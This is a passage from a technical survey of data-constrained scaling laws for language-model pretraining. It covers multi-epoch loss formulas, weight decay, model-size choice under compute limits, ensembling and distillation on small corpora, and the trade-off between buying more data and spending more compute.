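The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the effective-token formula, because Xu and colleagues first fitted its base law to tuned multi-epoch losses, so that law already included the benefit of repetition. They then fitted the constant for repeated tokens and got 0.024, which would make all repetitions together worth about 2% of one epoch.

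SoftQ's fitted value for E is not a reliable estimate of the true unpredictability of text. It is 0.31 when fitted to all 20 results, almost zero when the 400M-token results are left out, and 2.44 when fitted to Kim and colleagues' results, although both studies used the same source of web text. Losses on small corpora are far from the limit that E describes, so many values of E fit them equally well if the other constants are adjusted. Predictions for much larger corpora would depend heavily on which value was used.

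Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, also found a falling curve, in a different setting. Dense retrieval is a search method in which a network turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and matches those that are similar. They fine-tuned BERT language models of different sizes on 5,000 to 320,000 query-document pairs, continuing each run until it began to overfit. They recorded the lowest evaluation loss in each of 35 combinations and fitted

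L = 100.28/(N^0.16 × U^0.21)

Here N excludes embedding parameters, and U is the number of pairs rather than tokens. The fit explained 99% of the variation, compared with 96% for a formula that adds separate terms for model size and data. Doubling N lowers the loss by about 10% at every corpus size, and doubling U lowers it by about 14% at every model size.

Since the percentage is constant, a larger model reduces absolute loss most on the smallest datasets. This is the opposite of SoftQ, in which a larger model helps most when data is plentiful. One likely reason is that the BERT models had already been trained on other text. A larger one starts the task with more knowledge, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of extra parameters on a small dataset and gives little guidance for models trained from scratch.

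### Why tuned runs can keep improving

The formulas with a turning point do not contradict Kim and colleagues' tuned sweep, in which loss fell with every increase in model size, because the formulas describe a fixed training recipe and Kim and colleagues chose a new recipe for each size. Lovelace and colleagues fitted separate constants at each weight decay and kept the learning rate the same, and Bryant and Liu state that each of their fits applies to a single recipe. Xu and colleagues, like Kim and colleagues, changed the recipe with model size.

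Lovelace and colleagues' constants show how several loss curves that each fall and then rise can produce one that falls almost throughout. The table gives the loss predicted with the one-constant penalty for 200M tokens and eight epochs, using the constants fitted at each weight decay.

| Parameters | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.5 | Weight decay 1.0 | Weight decay 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
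| 100M | 3.36 | 3.34 | 3.42 | 3.93 |
| 250M | 3.27 | 3.19 | 3.22 | 3.64 |
| 500M | 3.35 | 3.18 | 3.15 | 3.48 |
| 1B | 3.66 | 3.30 | 3.16 | 3.37 |

At a weight decay of 0.1, the loss starts rising at about 250M parameters and is much higher by 1B. With the best weight decay in each row, the losses are 3.34, 3.19, 3.15 and 3.16, so the loss falls and then levels off. Stronger weight decay raises the loss of small models, so no single value is best at every size.

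These constants do not fully reproduce Kim and colleagues' result. At 2B parameters, the predicted loss is about 3.19 even with the best of the four weight decays and the number of epochs chosen again, so the curve eventually rises a little. That prediction extrapolates to a model four times larger than any in the multi-epoch runs and keeps the learning rate at 0.0002. Kim and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, and their 3.2B model showed no rise. Their measurement is better evidence about tuned models of that size than the extrapolation.

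If every model size will be trained with the same recipe, the formula therefore needs to let loss rise with parameter count, and it needs to be fitted to runs with that recipe. If each model will be retuned, SoftQ or a simple curve that levels off can be used instead. Constants fitted to tuned runs would underestimate the loss of larger untuned models, and constants fitted to untuned runs would overestimate the loss of larger tuned ones.

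### Fitting a formula to new runs

The one-constant penalty is the easiest to fit for a fixed recipe, and it needs a grid that includes some overfitted models:

1. Choose the recipe and decide whether to record the final or the lowest validation loss. The penalty above is for the final loss, so each run needs a complete learning-rate schedule.
2. Train several model sizes for one epoch on corpora of several sizes, and fit E, A, B, α and β to these runs.
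3. Train several sizes for different numbers of epochs on small corpora. Continue until the loss clearly rises in some of them.
4. Subtract the Chinchilla prediction from each multi-epoch loss, counting repeated tokens as fresh, and fit P to the residuals.
5. Plot the remaining errors against N, U and R. Add exponents only if the errors show a clear trend.
6. Refit without the largest models or corpora and check how well the formula predicts them.

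For example, suppose the Chinchilla fit gives a loss of 3.07 for a 250M model after eight epochs on 200M tokens, and the measured loss is 3.25. The residual is 0.18 and R × N/U is 8.75, so this run alone gives an estimate of P = 0.021. Other runs will give somewhat different values, so a single P is fitted to all of them together.

Lovelace and colleagues, like Bryant and Liu, minimised a Huber loss on the errors in the logarithm of the loss. The Huber loss treats small errors as ordinary least squares does but gives large ones less influence, so a few failed runs cannot dominate the fit. The search for the constants can stop at a poor solution, so both teams started it from many values. Lovelace and colleagues used 324 starting points for the Chinchilla constants.

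The units of N and U affect how stable the search is. If N is in the hundreds of millions, a small change in an exponent requires a large change in its coefficient. Bryant and Liu avoid this by dividing each variable by its geometric mean in the data, which makes each coefficient the size of its term near the middle of the grid.

Fitting each constant also requires runs in which it affects the loss. The overfitting constants require models of several sizes trained on small corpora, and the training constants require runs of different lengths. When Bryant and Liu fitted their formula to Hoffmann and colleagues' single-epoch runs, the overfitting term made up 64% of h at the middle of the grid, yet it barely depended on N. Because U and D are the same in a single epoch, it had become a second term for limited data.

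**Removing runs.** A run that crashed or used the wrong settings can be left out. Removing a run because its loss rose discards evidence of where the loss turns upward. Any limit on the number of epochs should therefore be set before looking at the losses, and the number of runs it excludes should be reported. Repeated runs help identify failures. In Muennighoff and colleagues' published data, runs with the same sizes and epoch counts usually agree closely, but in three cases they differ by 0.17 to 0.36 nats.

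**Mixing final and minimum losses.** A run's final loss can be well above its minimum, so a dataset that mixes the two can show a false effect of model size or number of epochs. One practical advantage of the minimum is that it varied little with learning rate in Fu and Zhan's fine-tuning runs, by only about 0.02 on average across a sixteenfold range. Those runs used constant learning rates and pre-trained models, so this may not hold for training from scratch.

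A formula can give a precise value for N* even if no model in the data is large enough to show a rise. For TinyStories with 2.2M tokens, Bryant and Liu's constants put N* at about 450M parameters, but their largest model had 29M. The 95% interval for γ runs from 0.007 to 0.053, and changing γ alone across that interval moves N* from about 13B to 140M, so the data barely constrain N*.

The one-constant penalty has a different problem when the epoch count is free to change. For 200M tokens at a weight decay of 0.1, the lowest loss it predicts with repetition is about 3.27. But the penalty vanishes at one epoch, so the predicted loss for an infinitely large model trained for one epoch is 3.24. Minimising the formula would therefore lead to a single epoch with trillions of parameters. With four constants, the lowest predicted loss with repetition is 3.21, and this problem disappears. Either version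 is safer when the search stays within the model sizes and epoch counts of the original runs.

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to resample the runs many times and refit the formula to each sample. This shows how much the constants vary, but it misses errors from using the wrong formula. Bryant and Liu suggest practising the extrapolation on existing data. They sort the runs by corpus size or compute, fit the formula to the lowest 40%, predict the rest and record the errors. They repeat this with larger shares, up to 85%.

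The middle 90% of the recorded errors gives a range for the next prediction. If errors of 5% are common, the formula is not accurate enough to choose between two model sizes whose predicted losses differ by 1%.

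## Choosing a model size for a fixed corpus

The best model size for a given corpus depends on what else is limited. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) distinguishes compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound training, and the best size for the same corpus can differ between them. A developer who can buy more text can also choose the size of the corpus.

### When training compute is limited

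A compute budget fixes the product of model size and number of epochs. Since C ≈ 6ND and D is U times the number of epochs, N × epochs ≈ C/(6U). With 250M unique tokens and 5 × 10^18 operations, the product is about 3.3 billion. Training a 280M model for 12 epochs, a 500M model for 7 or a 700M model for 5 gives a product of 3.4 to 3.5 billion, so all three runs use about the same compute.

Muennighoff and colleagues favour smaller models and more epochs than the Chinchilla law suggests. In their fitted formula, extra parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens, so most additional compute should go to epochs. They tested this with 25B unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 operations. A 6.34B-parameter model trained for 9.7 epochs reached a loss of 2.359, while an 8.67B-parameter model trained for 7.1 epochs, chosen using the Chinchilla law, reached 2.376. The smaller model also did better on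 downstream tasks and needs less compute to run.

They applied the same formula to Galactica, a family of scientific language models. The largest has 120B parameters and was trained for 4.25 epochs on 106B unique tokens. For the same compute, the formula gives 40B parameters and 12.75 epochs. They did not train the smaller model, and they caution that their constants come from web text.

Lovelace and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Under their four-constant penalty, more repetition eventually does harm, and beyond that point extra compute should go to a larger model trained for fewer epochs. They attribute the disagreement to poorly fitting Chinchilla constants in the original analysis, which produced a low limit on effective parameters and so favoured small models. With refitted constants, the recommendation for 25B unique tokens switches to larger models and fewer epochs.

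The measured result at 25B tokens may have little to do with repetition. With the Chinchilla constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the C4 runs, the 6.34B model has a predicted loss about 0.005 nats lower than the 8.67B model, even if every repeated token counts as fresh. The original constants may therefore have given too large a model for this setup. With a repetition penalty added, the one-constant version still predicts a lower loss for the smaller model, but the four-constant version predicts a lower loss for the larger one, both by less than 0.01 nats.

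A better test is to train the model that each formula recommends. Lovelace and colleagues did this for three budgets, using constants fitted to their own runs. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens | Compute | Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | Chinchilla | 280M | 12 | 25.31 | 3.23 |
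| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | Effective tokens and parameters | 500M | 7 | 23.91 | 3.17 |
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | Penalty, four constants | 700M | 5 | 22.90 | 3.13 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 390M | 8 | 18.95 | 2.94 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | Effective tokens and parameters | 550M | 6 | 18.65 | 2.93 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | Penalty, four constants | 700M | 5 | 18.48 | 2.92 |
| 500M | 2 × 10^19 | Chinchilla | 700M | 10 | 20.44 | 3.02 |
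| 500M | 2 × 10^19 | Effective tokens and parameters | 950M | 7 | 19.34 | 2.96 |
| 500M | 2 × 10^19 | Penalty, four constants | 2.2B | 3 | 17.73 | 2.88 |

The largest model did best each time. On 500M tokens, the model size chosen by the Chinchilla law did worse when the compute budget doubled, because part of the extra compute went into two more epochs. With refitted constants, the effective-token formula also gives larger models than the Chinchilla law, so the table does not test the original advice to use smaller models. But the smallest models with the most epochs did worst, so even smaller models are unlikely to have helped.

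The middle budget is weaker evidence than the other two. Its best two models differ by only 0.009 nats, which is about the size of seed noise, and the 700M model used 11% more compute than the 390M model, as estimated by 6ND with exact parameter counts. The 700M model also had the best average over 19 downstream tasks, at 1.30 bits per byte against 1.35 for the 390M model. In a rerun of the 700M model, perplexity barely changed but the downstream average worsened to 1.36, so that advantage was probably noise.

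All nine models used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and no early stopping. Both choices probably favoured the larger models, because small models tend to need higher learning rates and the smaller models here had more epochs to overfit. Tuning the learning rate for each size might narrow the gaps.

The two teams also tested different situations. The one-constant penalty is proportional to R × N/U, which was about 2 for both models trained on 25B tokens but 11 to 12 for the three models trained on 250M tokens. The choice between seven and ten epochs matters little when a corpus has several tokens per parameter, but it can raise the loss by more than 0.1 nats when parameters outnumber tokens, as the third budget in the table shows.

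Chai and Xiong give a third answer, which is to increase model size and epochs together and then stop. They fitted a formula to models of 23M to 361M parameters. At each compute budget, the run it predicts to be best trains on 16 to 24 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, so size and epochs each grow roughly as the square root of compute. For 500M unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164M parameters and 5.3 epochs, which takes about 2.6 × 10^18 operations, and it rises with any further compute.

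Lovelace and colleagues' 2.2B model used nearly eight times that compute on a corpus of the same size and still improved on their 700M model. Both results can be right because Chai and Xiong searched only runs with at least five total tokens per parameter, and the 2.2B model had 0.7. Their minimum is the best point within that range and does not rule out a lower loss at much larger sizes.

For a corpus of a few hundred million tokens, about five epochs is therefore a reasonable first choice, with the rest of the compute going into parameters. Weight decay can matter as much as the split. Lovelace and colleagues also trained the best predicted configuration at each of two weight decays:

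| Unique tokens | Compute | Weight decay 0.1 | Perplexity | Weight decay 1.0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10^18 | 350M, 6 epochs | 23.38 | 350M, 6 epochs | 22.93 |
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 700M, 5 epochs | 22.91 | 550M, 6 epochs | 21.66 |
| 250M | 1 × 10^19 | 3B, 2 epochs | 23.13 | 1B, 6 epochs | 20.34 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 700M, 5 epochs | 18.52 | 830M, 4 epochs | 18.75 |
| 500M | 3 × 10^19 | 5B, 2 epochs | 18.16 | 2.5B, 4 epochs | 16.63 |

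With 250M tokens and a compute budget of 5 × 10^18 operations, raising the weight decay lowered the loss by 0.056 nats, while following the penalty formula instead of the effective-token formula lowered it by 0.043. Doubling the compute budget did not lower the loss at the usual weight decay, but lowered it by a further 0.063 nats at the stronger one. The advice to train very large models for two epochs applies mainly when there is too little regularisation.

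According to the fitted formulas, a weight decay of 1.0 starts to outperform 0.5 at about 1.1 × 10^18 operations for 100M unique tokens, 3.8 × 10^18 for 200M and 1.4 × 10^19 for 400M. These thresholds assume the same low learning rate.

### When only data is limited

A developer with compute to spare can train one very large model, or train several smaller ones independently and average their predictions. Kim and colleagues compared the two approaches on 200M tokens.

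They averaged logits, which are the scores that a network converts into probabilities. For K models, the ensemble's probability for a token is

p = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all tokens sum to one. The ensemble's loss equals the average loss of its members plus the average of ln Z. Since Z is never above 1, the ensemble is never worse than its average member.

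Suppose only tokens A, B and C are possible and A is correct. One model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, so each has a loss of 1.20. The geometric means of the two models' probabilities are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.24. Dividing by their sum, Z = 0.79, gives A a probability of 0.38 in the ensemble, for a loss of 0.97. The loss fell because the models made different mistakes, which partly cancelled. If both models had given B 0.6 and C 0.1, averaging would have changed nothing.

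Kim and colleagues estimated how low the loss could go in each case by fitting curves to their runs:

| What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| Size of one model, with tuned regularisation | 3.43 |
| Number of 300M models, with the best settings for a single model | 3.34 |
| Number of 300M models, with settings chosen for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Both the number of models and their size | 3.17 |

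An ensemble works well when each member trains for twice as many epochs as the best single model of the same size, with half the weight decay and the same learning rate. For 300M-parameter models, this means 32 epochs instead of 16 and a weight decay of 0.8 instead of 1.6. The rule held in every setting tested except 1.4B-parameter models on 200M tokens, where halving the weight decay did not help.

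Each member then overfits more. A 300M model trained this way has a loss of 3.71 on its own, against 3.57 with the best single-model settings, so the rule does harm unless the ensemble is large enough. Kim and colleagues found that the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrinks roughly as 1/K. Applying that to the figures above gives these approximate losses, with the fitted law for single models in the last column:

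| 300M models | Total parameters | Single-model settings | Ensemble settings | One model of the same total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300M | 3.57 | 3.71 | 3.60 |
| 2 | 600M | 3.46 | 3.49 | 3.51 |
| 3 | 900M | 3.42 | 3.42 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 1.2B | 3.40 | 3.38 | 3.47 |
| 8 | 2.4B | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.45 |

The ordinary settings are better for two models, and the special settings become better at about four. The estimates agree with the measurements Kim and colleagues report, in which three models beat the single-model limit of 3.43 and eight reached 3.32.

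The ensemble need not take much more compute to train. Training three 300M models for 16 epochs each takes about 1.7 × 10^19 operations, compared with 1.3 × 10^19 for one 1.4B model at 8 epochs. On Kim and colleagues' three multiple-choice tests, an ensemble of five 300M models averaged 63.0% and the tuned 1.4B model averaged 60.7%.

An ensemble can only do so well if its members are too small. The estimated loss limit for ensembles of 150M models was above 3.43, so a single large model would eventually beat any number of them. The 3.17 figure is much less certain than the others because it comes from a curve fitted to four points that are themselves extrapolations. The best ensemble Kim and colleagues actually trained, five 1.4B models, reached a loss that they estimate the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match.

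### Why averaging helps, and reasons for doubt

Averaging cancels errors that differ from run to run, but not those that all the models share. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* makes this exact for squared error in a model with random features:

error of K models = shared error + (error of one model − shared error)/K

The theory analyses the case where the number of parameters equals the number of samples. In that case, the error shared by the ensemble's members stays bounded as training continues, while the rest of the error keeps growing. Larger ensembles can therefore train for at least as long as smaller ones, which fits Kim and colleagues' rule of doubling the epochs.

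Kim and colleagues favour another explanation, from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. If several features of the data each allow a good prediction, a single network tends to learn only some of them. Networks with different random seeds learn different ones, and the average can use them all. In Kim and colleagues' runs, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the text gave most of the benefit, and the order mattered slightly more.

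The models have to train separately. When Kim and colleagues trained ten models jointly as one network, the loss was only 0.02 lower than for a single model. Averaging the weights of separately trained models, instead of their predictions, lowered test scores to about 35%, close to guessing. But weight averaging worked when they continued training an existing model, because the copies' weights had stayed close to each other.

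In Kim and colleagues' tests, 1.4B-parameter models trained from different seeds still differed enough for averaging their predictions to help. An ensemble of five had an average score of 64.4%, compared with 60.7% for a single model with its own best settings and 58.9% for a single model with the ensemble's settings. Some theories of scaling predict instead that an ensemble should not beat one larger model. In these theories, different seeds produce increasingly similar predictions as networks get wider, so one wide network already does what averaging would do. Kim and colleagues cite Ruben and colleagues (2024) and Vyas and colleagues (2023) for this view.

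*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* also reports that, on 100M tokens and at equal compute, four models had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width. But all of them trained for the same number of steps, and larger models reach their lowest loss sooner, so the wide model might have done better with a shorter run.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives a more general proof that, under its assumed scaling laws, an ensemble of any fixed size eventually beats a single model that uses the same compute. However, the proof requires the amount of text to grow with the models in compute-optimal proportion, which is impossible with a fixed corpus. The case for ensembles on scarce data therefore rests on experiments, the largest of which used 1.6B tokens.

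Ensembles can help with a small specialised corpus too. Kim and colleagues continued training a 3B Llama model on mathematical text. One copy trained for four epochs on 4B tokens averaged 35.8% on three mathematics tests, and an ensemble of eight copies averaged 40.6%. A single copy trained on the full 73B tokens, with settings close to the original ones, scored 39.2%.

### When the model has to be cheap to run

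A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to generate each token, so with enough use, running it can take more compute than training it. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that counting this compute favours smaller models trained on more tokens. With a fixed corpus, the extra tokens can only come from repeating the data or from text generated by another model.

An ensemble makes the problem worse, since every member has to process every token. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) proposes picking one member at random and sampling the next token from it alone. This gives the same distribution as sampling from the average of the members' probabilities. But Kim and colleagues averaged logits, and the difference can matter. In the three-token example, averaging probabilities leaves A at 0.3, no higher than in either model. The method also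 requires all the members to stay available.

Distillation moves the cost from use to training. A teacher, which can be an ensemble, generates text, and a smaller student model learns from that text. Kim and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. They trained eight 300M models on the 200M-token corpus, using the ensemble settings.
2. They had the models generate 10B tokens of text without any prompt.
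3. They trained a new 300M model on nine parts generated text to one part real text, going through the real text 16 times.

The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best ordinary 300M model. It therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement while needing an eighth of the compute to run. Its loss was also below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained directly on the corpus. Its average test score was 62.0%, and the tuned 1.4B model's was 60.7%.

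The student did better when trained on text from individual ensemble members than on text from the averaged ensemble, so generation does not require running all eight models at once. The best weight decay for the student was the usual 0.1, probably because the generated text limits how closely the student can fit the real corpus.

The whole procedure takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, roughly 27 times as many as training one tuned 300M model. That is about 1.5 × 10^20 more than training a single 1.4B model, but the finished model uses 2.2 × 10^9 fewer operations per token, so the savings offset the extra training after about 70 billion tokens. For a developer who expects to process fewer tokens than that, the lower loss would have to justify the remaining extra compute.

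Self-distillation is a version that takes less compute, in which the teacher is a single model of the same size as the student. A 300M teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a 300M student with a loss of 3.43. The student needed real text as well as generated text to improve on its teacher. With equal amounts of training, it reached 3.44 on an equal mixture of the two and 4.07 on generated text alone, which is worse than the teacher.

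A student model can beat the model that wrote its training text. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory explains this by treating the student as a hidden ensemble of two, because it learns some features from the teacher and others from its own random start. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) supports this theory, since ensembling self-distilled models did not lower the loss limit that ordinary ensembles reach. Combining ensembling with rephrasing of the original documents lowered that limit by at least 0.12 nats. A developer who plans to use an ensemble should therefore prioritise rephrased text over self-distillation when spending extra compute.

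### When more data can be bought

If text has a price, the size of the corpus becomes part of the choice. Bryant and Liu write the total cost of a training run as

cost = (price per unique token) × U + (price per operation) × 6ND

The best allocation of a given budget is the combination of model size (N), amount of text (U) and training length (D) that minimises the predicted loss. At that point, one more dollar lowers the loss by the same amount whether it pays for a larger model, more text or longer training. If a dollar of text helps more than a dollar of compute, the developer can lower the loss by moving money from compute to text until the two help equally.

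The answer depends on how many operations cost as much as one token. Bryant and Liu give an example for a budget equal to about 10^22 operations:

| Operations per token price | Typical source | N | U | Epochs | Share spent on data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | free text | 5.2B | 320B | 1 | 0% | 2.14 |
| 10^10 | web text | 4.4B | 120B | 2.7 | 12% | 2.14 |
| 10^12 | licensed text | 1.2B | 6.3B | 80 | 63% | 2.30 |
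| 10^13 | expert labels or simulations | 210M | 860M | 1,250 | 86% | 2.66 |

As data gets more expensive, the best corpus and the best model both get smaller, and the number of epochs rises. These trends are plausible, but the numbers are only illustrative, because Bryant and Liu chose the constants of the overfitting term instead of fitting them. The epoch counts are particularly doubtful, because extra epochs can never raise the loss in their formula, whereas the best runs on small text corpora have used tens of epochs at most.

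Developers can improve training instead of buying more text, and Kim and colleagues' estimates allow a rough comparison of the two. Their ensemble of five 1.4B models did as well on 200M tokens as the standard recipe would on about 750M, so it replaces a purchase of about 550M tokens. If each model trains for 16 epochs, the ensemble takes about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, or 2.4 × 10^11 for each token not bought. That is above the table's price for web text and below its price for licensed text, so buying looks better for ordinary web pages and the ensemble for anything much more expensive. Serving costs would favour buying, unless the developer distils the ensemble.

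This comparison assumes that the new text resembles the old. Web pages, for example, are a poor substitute for medical notes, even if they cost very little per token.

### A decision procedure

The procedure below starts with the cheapest option and moves to more expensive ones only if they are likely to help.

1. Calculate C/(6U), the affordable product of parameters and epochs. If it allows only a few epochs at the sizes under consideration, compute is the limit. Compare two or three sizes along that product, starting near five epochs.
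2. Stop at the minimum of the sweep if the recipe has to stay fixed, or if there is no compute for a new search at each size. When two sizes differ by less than the seed noise, take the smaller one, since it is cheaper to run.
3. Retune and go larger if training loss is still falling with size while validation loss rises, and weight decay is still near 0.1. Search again over weight decay, learning rate and epochs at each size. Keep going as long as a doubling of N lowers the loss by clearly more than the noise.
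4. Before each further doubling, train a second copy of the current best model with a new seed and average the logits. If this lowers the loss more than the last doubling did, split the parameters across several models instead.
5. If the result is too expensive to run, distil it into the largest model that fits the serving budget.

Training a second copy also makes it possible to estimate how much a larger ensemble could gain. If the gap between an ensemble's loss and its limit shrinks as 1/K, where K is the number of models, the limit is about twice the loss of the pair minus the average loss of the single models. For Kim and colleagues' 300M models with single-model settings, that is 2 × 3.455 − 3.57, or 3.34. The estimate doubles any noise in the pair's loss, so it is worth checking with a third model before training eight.

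For a corpus of 200M tokens of web text, the results above suggest these starting points:

| Training compute | Parameters × epochs | First runs to try |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^18 | 1.7 billion | One model of about 330M for 5 epochs, weight decay 0.5 |
| 2 × 10^19 | 17 billion | Three 300M models for 16 epochs each, weight decay 1.6; or one 1.4B model for 8 epochs, weight decay 3.2 |
| 2 × 10^20 | 170 billion | Five 1.4B models for 16 epochs each, weight decay 3.2; or eight 300M models distilled into one |

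The first row assumes a peak learning rate of 0.0002. The others assume 0.003 for the 300M models and 0.001 for the 1.4B models. The best values for a different corpus or optimiser could easily differ from these by a factor of two or more, so these are starting points for a search.

The developer should test a model size chosen by formula by training that model and at least one smaller and one larger model at equal compute. For example, the smaller model could have half the parameters and train for twice the epochs, and the larger could have twice the parameters and train for half the epochs. Calculating 6ND from the exact parameter counts will catch comparisons in which one model gets 10% more compute. If the smallest or largest model performs best, the developer should also test a size beyond it.

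The last check compares the finished model or ensemble, as it will run in practice, with the next smaller option on held-out text not used for tuning. The larger option should do better by more than the noise. If the smaller one does equally well on the task that matters, a lower validation loss is a weak reason to choose the larger one.
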